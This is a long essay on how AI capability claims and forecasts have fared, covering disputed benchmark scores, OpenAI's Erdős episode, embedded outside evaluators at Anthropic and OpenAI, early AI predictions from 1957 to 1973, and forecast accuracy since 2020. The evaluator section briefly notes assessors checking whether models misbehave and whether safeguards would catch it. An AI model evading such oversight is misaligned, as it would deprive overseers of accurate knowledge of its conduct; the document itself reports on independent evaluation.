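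The secrecy cast doubt on a score that may well have been honest. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems but said that Epoch "can't vouch" for the score until it had run its own test. Glazer also argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results, but this argument is weaker, since a record score helps to sell a model. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the dispute over o3 was more about when models would solve such problems than whether they would.

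### One model, two scores

OpenAI has also argued that a test understated its models' abilities. ARC-AGI-3's standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI clearly benefits from the higher figure, but the objection is sound. Someone who saw only the 7.8% on the leaderboard would have underestimated what OpenAI's customers could do with the model.

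Five weeks later GPT-6 Astra got its two very different scores, one with the standard software and the other with an adapter that keeps the reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, says that the standard software compares all companies' models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with its maker's own features. ARC Prize now reports both scores. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's scores for it.

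| Software | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Adapted | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 99.9% | 100% |

OpenAI's launch scorecard listed Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% with the standard software, a gap of 92 points. intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, called this "extremely misleading" because OpenAI had estimated in its own note that Sol would score about 30% with the adapter. The gain would still have been remarkable if both models had used the same setup, at 55 points with the standard software or about 70 with the adapter.

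ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and each of the model's two headline scores is the highest of the six. This matters little with the adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but much more with the standard software, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Scores with the adapter also have almost no room to improve, so in November only the standard score could show that GPT-6.2 was better at these games than its predecessor.

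### From press release to headline

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening description of the model without mentioning the adapter. Several writers immediately supplied the missing context. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, led with the lower score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstated the case, since the adapter can't play the games by itself. The developer Simon Willison praised the result but gave both scores. They could do this because ARC Prize had published its full table on launch day.

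Journalists who have only the announcement tend to repeat it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the press release had it | News stories, if it did not |
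|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that goes beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration therefore existed before a journalist saw the story. The study can't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a press officer and a reporter might each have exaggerated an exciting finding independently. It also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so universities may have been risking their credibility without any benefit.

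The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because universities don't sell the findings they announce. Sumner and colleagues could also check every press release against a peer-reviewed paper, but an AI company's launch post is often the first and fullest account of its results. A similar study of AI would have to check launch posts against tables like ARC Prize's, which don't exist for most of the scores.

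### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which of Paul Erdős's hundreds of mathematical problems are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune (2025), because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

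The mathematics in those papers was not in doubt, and finding ten solutions that a specialist had missed is useful work. Weil's mistake was to blur who deserved credit for the solutions. "Found solutions" could mean either locating existing solutions or producing new ones, and his readers naturally took it to mean producing new ones.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But a careless post, though good evidence of how a company checks its announcements, reveals little about how fast its models are improving. Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a belief that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about a problem Erdős posed in 1946.

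OpenAI handled this announcement differently, publishing supporting remarks by mathematicians including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom himself, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). That article's headline ends "for real this time", and Mentat's *The redemption proof* also presents the new result as a follow-up to the earlier mistake.

An invented example shows how much a false claim can weaken later announcements, and why endorsements from outside mathematicians helped. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has solved a given open problem. The reader expects OpenAI to announce every real success and to mistakenly announce 2% of failures as successes. An announcement then raises the reader's estimate to 85%. If the Erdős episode convinces the reader that the rate of mistaken announcements is 20%, the next announcement raises the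 estimate only to 36%. But if independent mathematicians also endorse the result, and they would endorse every real success and one in 20 false ones, the estimate rises to 92%.

The episode probably made people slower to believe the first true results, though the evidence is mostly a few headlines. It can't explain all the disbelief, because Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematics as fantasy three months before Weil's post.

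### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* includes a prediction that more errors will turn up. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors people found in a day. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them.

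The release reported how many problems the model had attempted, which most capability claims leave out. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it made progress on 372, or about 9%. Without the success rate, readers might think the model solves whatever it tries, but from the rate alone they might not realize that human mathematicians had left these problems open. Readers need both figures, which are missing when a company publishes only its best example.

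Disputes about credit continued in 2026, although the proofs were sound. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method behind its Navier–Stokes solution after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies it saw that work and says the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Both sides have something to gain, since Alpöge's employer is OpenAI's main rival. Later in October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of the strong nuclear force, is well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it depends on.

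A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not where the idea came from, which is the question Weil got wrong. The answer affects the capability claim as well as people's reputations. A model that completes a method devised by people has shown less than a model that invents the method, even if the final theorem is the same.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't rerun a company's research the way they can rerun a puzzle test. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and the following month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff now had "employee-like access". Anthropic gave six of them equipment and desks in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees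 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

The earlier terms were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, though an unused veto may still make an evaluator cautious. Even so, such reviews had some effect. After an earlier one, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match METR's updated review.

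The most informative check so far concerns a claim that was too modest. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it placed the speedup below two, which was the more comfortable answer for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models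 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's headline, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, also depended on choices of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times the old rate, other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A company looking for a striking number could have announced that figure, but METR treated it as very loose evidence and published the range.

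Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which applies. The terms did let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are missing.

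*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no before the new arrangement began. METR has few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. METR has acknowledged the friendships, and its only payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment was free use of Anthropic's models. Its public disagreement about the early-warning threshold suggests it can say unwelcome things, but it has no power to make Anthropic do anything.

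OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

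*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its public account, because employees often know things that no document records. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

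These assessors will study whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it. None of them is assigned to check the scores in OpenAI's launch announcements, so a customer who wants to know which version, software and comparison produced a score still depends on the organisations that run the tests.

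## The famous failed predictions of 1957 to 1973

People who doubt that advanced AI will arrive soon often cite a handful of old predictions by famous researchers that machines would match people within 10 or 20 years. They argue that if the founders of the field were so wrong, today's short timelines are probably hype too. Luke Muehlhauser checked many of the old predictions against their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was studying the risks of advanced AI. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

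### Herbert Simon's forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and his colleague Allen Newell, who had written the talk with him, published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Its subtitle called their method "the next advance in operations research", so Simon was recommending his own work to people who might use it. He also told them about a program he had built with Newell and Clifford Shaw that could discover proofs of mathematical theorems (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

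Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A chess player quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalls laughing at the chess prediction, having read about the program behind it. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online archive of failed forecasts, notes that no computer took the title until Deep Blue in 1997. The chess prediction came true, but after 40 years instead of ten.

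His broadest claim in the talk was that machines would come to handle every kind of problem that people do. He gave no date for this beyond a "visible future".

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the job for which they give up the least other work. Suppose a machine can check 1,000 invoices or dig two ditches in a day, and a person can check 50 invoices or dig one ditch. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 500 invoices for each ditch it digs, while the person gives up only 50, so the person should dig. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some unstructured problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to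 face.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. The passage only partly supports this reading. People can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, as in the example, and Simon presented the twenty-year claim as a statement about technology, separate from the economics. Simon was blunter elsewhere that year. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes him as expecting machines that could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

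The technical forecast failed, but the economic one did much better. Simon's 1960 predictions about how people and machines would divide up work are rarely quoted, yet Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that they "hold up remarkably well".

### I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky

The mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine that could design better machines, setting off an "explosion" of progress. He gave dates for it, or for something close to it, four times.

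| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that could design its successor | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far beyond any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's forecast date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, a ratio of 2 on the test for receding deadlines, though an honest forecaster's date can slip that fast. He was also more careful than his peers. He gave ranges, and his 1959 estimate applied only if the machine arrived within a century, which he thought "odds on". But all four forecasts were too early.

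Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that he was convinced that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

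In 1967 the trade magazine Electronics reported that Minsky generally avoided the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction. He called his machine a "visually controlled manipulator" instead. He evidently worried about sensational coverage, which he received in 1970.

### The Life article

On 20 November 1970 *Life*, a popular American magazine, ran *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long story about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The journalist, Brad Darrach, described the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour and looking into each room until it found a block on a platform. He wrote that it pushed a ramp into place, drove up and nudged the block off, and that he got gooseflesh.

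Darrach then quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Other researchers found this a little wishful and commonly answered "give us 15 years", but according to Darrach they all agreed that the machine would come. He also mentioned doubters, most of whom he described as engineers preoccupied with hardware.

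Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser cites one history of AI that mentions a long written rebuttal and another that mentions a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up", and that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that intelligent machines might take four to 400 years. He may have misremembered in his own favor, since the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing that range is from 1981. But his original denial is harder to dismiss, because he made it years before the forecast could fail.

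The rest of the article gives little reason to trust Darrach. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although one historian says it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach put its speed at four miles an hour, but Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, remembers it as slow and laborious and thinks it probably never travelled a full kilometre in its working life (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*).

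Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers throughout his visit. Kuipers and colleagues confirm that the team changed computers in 1970. But Darrach didn't invent the task with the ramp. *1967*, a page on a website about early robots, has photographs of Shakey doing it in October 1969, and the robot did use baseboards to find its way. Perhaps Darrach saw a film or heard a description and wrote it up as something he had watched.

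None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted, since a reporter who gets a robot wrong can still quote a person correctly. But the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed, especially as he had written "within a generation" three years earlier.

The quotation is now better known than the denial. AGIRecord's *Marvin Minsky* lists it as a failed prediction, due in 1978. *This week in The History of AI* repeats it and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". The quotation suits anyone collecting failed predictions because it has a famous name, a short deadline and a funny list of skills. The article is also easy to find online, whereas Muehlhauser ended his study by asking whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal.

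### What other researchers expected

Two years after the *Life* article, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI answered a survey about when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Donald Michie, who ran the leading British AI laboratory in Edinburgh, reported the results.

| Expected wait, from 1972 | Deadline | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
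| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | None | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median date was around 2014. About three quarters of respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, so the agreement on 15 years that Darrach suggested either never existed or ended within two years. Nearly 60% of all respondents still predicted too early a date, since by almost anyone's definition no computer had reached adult human level by 2022. Respondents don't seem to have given probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005.

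Some prominent scientists had doubted the early dates for years. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer could eventually do with better programs. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Pierce said he wasn't an expert on computers, but McCarthy and Minsky failed to change his mind.

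In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the critique weak, thought it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that in the 1960s he might have believed the optimists after 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after 40 hours.

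### The money and the caution that followed

Early AI research depended on a few large sponsors, most of them military, and Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the field's health depended on persuading them that spectacular success was near. SRI's proposal for Shakey, which *1967* reproduces, offered the US Air Force machines for reconnaissance in the 1970s. Peter Hart, who worked on the robot, recalls in Kuipers and colleagues that the real motive was to combine the different branches of AI in one machine. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, admitted in 1982 that when money was short researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

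Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no computer could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its support. In 1973 the British government used a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill to justify ending support for AI at all but two universities. Haigh says that the research council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Michie's own survey had shown that most of his colleagues were much more cautious than the famous quotations suggest, but this evidently didn't protect him.

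American funding cuts also had other causes. According to Haigh, Congress barred ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use in 1973 because of worries during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities. A missed forecast about chess had little to do with that decision. The Shakey project had already ended in 1972, when ARPA shifted its interest from robots to other kinds of AI.

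Many histories date the first "AI winter", a period of lost faith and funding, to about 1973 or 1974, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook describes a "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973. Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Haigh argues that there was no first winter, because membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. These accounts measure different things, since a few elite laboratories could lose easy funding while the field as a whole kept growing.

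The historians Muehlhauser read agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realized how hard general intelligence would be to achieve and had become wary of predicting it. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

Companies then began selling narrower products called expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had drawn from interviews with specialists. The best known configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Investment in AI grew from millions of dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three companies in the business, warned that without massive public spending, America would fall behind Japan in computing. These promoters stressed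 urgency but did not promise human-level AI. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, his sequel in Communications of the ACM, that most customers struggled to maintain the systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own.

At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of an "AI winter", a phrase modelled on "nuclear winter". In his worst case, military projects, Japan's programme and the start-ups would all fail within about five years, and nobody would be able to get money for AI. He called this unlikely, but Haigh says it happened much as he described by the end of the decade.

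### How the famous failures were chosen

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong. A list of such forecasts made in 1995 would have had a failure rate of 100%, even if most researchers had been well calibrated. It could not have included the forecasts of the 42% in Michie's survey who expected to wait more than 50 years, because their dates had not passed.

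People who gave no date are missing too. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and he suspects that doubters had less reason than optimists to write about it. The cleaned version of the database that Armstrong and Sotala studied has 65 forecasts, only five of them by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser puts 29 in a final "other" group, but that number should be 19 if the total is right. He also found several early forecasts that the compilers had missed.

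Collectors then favour predictions that are short and sound foolish. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who soon afterwards directed ARPA's funding of computer research, made a forecast that was more honest about the uncertainty than Simon's but is much less quotable. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking alone until 1980. He suggested that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years, but added that it could be "10 or 500".

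This selection doesn't excuse the founders. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, within its first ten years, and they founded the three leading laboratories. The overconfident forecasts therefore came from the people sponsors were most likely to hear. But their forecasts are a poor guide to the whole field. The 1972 survey is much better evidence, and it shows that the field was divided and on the whole too optimistic.

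## How forecasts made since 2020 have scored

The founders of AI research expected too much too soon. Since 2020, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores and sales would rise, though they were right that it would not quickly transform jobs or economic growth. Company leaders have been the main group to predict advances too early, and how early they were depends on which of their statements one scores.

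### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The best model scored 50.3% on MATH, where the forecasters expected 12.7%, and 67.5% on MMLU, where they expected 57.1%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in which 169 specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

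| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Unlikely things do happen, and one burst of progress in language models led to all four results, so they are not four separate surprises. But general caution can't explain why these forecasters underestimated AI progress, because they were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

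Metaculus forecasts from the same years were more balanced. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions about AI progress, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasts of test scores were too low and those of computing power and the number of research papers were too high, with no overall bias. Prieto doubts that some of the overestimates matter, because one measure counted the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly don't train AI. Open Philanthropy funds work on AI risk and might have liked a finding that forecasters had underestimated progress, so a mixed result from its own analyst is fairly credible.

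AI researchers forecast AI progress less accurately in 2022 than in 2016. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new sample the same questions. Alexander graded both sets of forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, while the 2022 group had predicted nine too late and none too early. Eight of those nine arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving. ChatGPT came out three months after the second survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

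Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a date that sounds reasonable, far enough away to respect the difficulty of the problem and near enough to support the people working on it. If he is right, the wish to sound reasonable can make forecasts late as easily as early. The typical date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, a ratio of 0.5 on the test for receding deadlines. But researchers don't always keep the same distance, as Grace and colleagues found when the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

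Alexander's good mark for the 2016 group's forecasts also depended on when he gave it. That group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. AI had not reached that milestone in 2023, so it didn't count against either group. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which makes the 2016 group's date about 40 years too late and the 2022 group's about 11 years too late.

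### The record for 2025 and 2026

Since summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (including computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd joined the panel and later scored his own answers. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

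| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
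| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

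Only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high.

The programming forecast is the most striking miss, but also the least precisely measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost five years early. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and 53% would mean eight. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts underestimated the pace of progress on either figure, but a test this small can't show exactly by how much.

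The panel underestimated the time horizon, forecasting for December roughly what AI could already do in May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours, and closed on 11 May. Three days before it closed, METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon then doubled only every seven months, as in the older, slower trend, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of the year, compared with the six Todd had forecast.

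These misses have changed the panel's long-range views only a little. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI means a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Counting the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI is as likely as not is nearer 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. Nobody can score that date yet, but panellists who expected programming scores to take five years and saw them reached within weeks have some reason to doubt it.

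### Mathematics

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was far too low, while the AI Digest group's was almost exactly right. Half of that group expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, but Epoch AI found that members with later timelines forecast just as accurately. When members made their forecasts mattered more than their timelines. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score exceeded the median of the forecasts made before the announcement. The released version of o3 later scored only about 10%, so customers could not reproduce the announced result, but forecasters who started from it still ended up closer to the truth than those who ignored it.

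Todd attributes part of his error to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. On a test where scores are doubling, that mistake leads to a forecast that a model at 10% will reach 12% over the next similar period, when it would reach 20%.

Forecasts of original mathematics were even further off. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed researchers about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. Todd reports a median of about 2054. The AI Impacts website presents the survey under a heading that begins *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and describes AI as coming "sooner than we thought". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey.

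The LEAP experts, asked in August and September 2025, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts their chance for 2040 at 60%. A 10% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, and Todd's 7% gets 0.86. Both are worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed 50%, but one event can't show that the experts' 10% forecasts are wrong in general. The researchers' 2054 is harder to score, since we can't tell from a median alone what chance they gave to 2026.

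Strict resolution criteria make some forecasts of AI progress in mathematics look more conservative than they are. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question counts a solution only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Someone who expected the proof in 2026 could reasonably have named a date several years later to allow time for publication.

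### Revenue, jobs and growth

Revenue is a useful check on hype because customers have to pay. The AI Digest group started from an outdated figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI found that correcting it would have raised the group's revenue forecast only to about $19 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Many members assumed that revenue would double or triple in the year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even AI 2027, despite its bold dates, forecast that the largest AI company would be taking in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected, since his median revenue forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

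Forecasts of slow change in the wider economy were right. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. He judges that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. This success is weaker evidence about forecasters' skill than their misses are, because assuming that next year will resemble this one gets GDP roughly right in most years. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change.

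Jobs for beginners may be an exception. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but about 7% at the time of LEAP's survey in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay at that level until 2040. Some panellists attributed the drop to AI, and others to the general economy.

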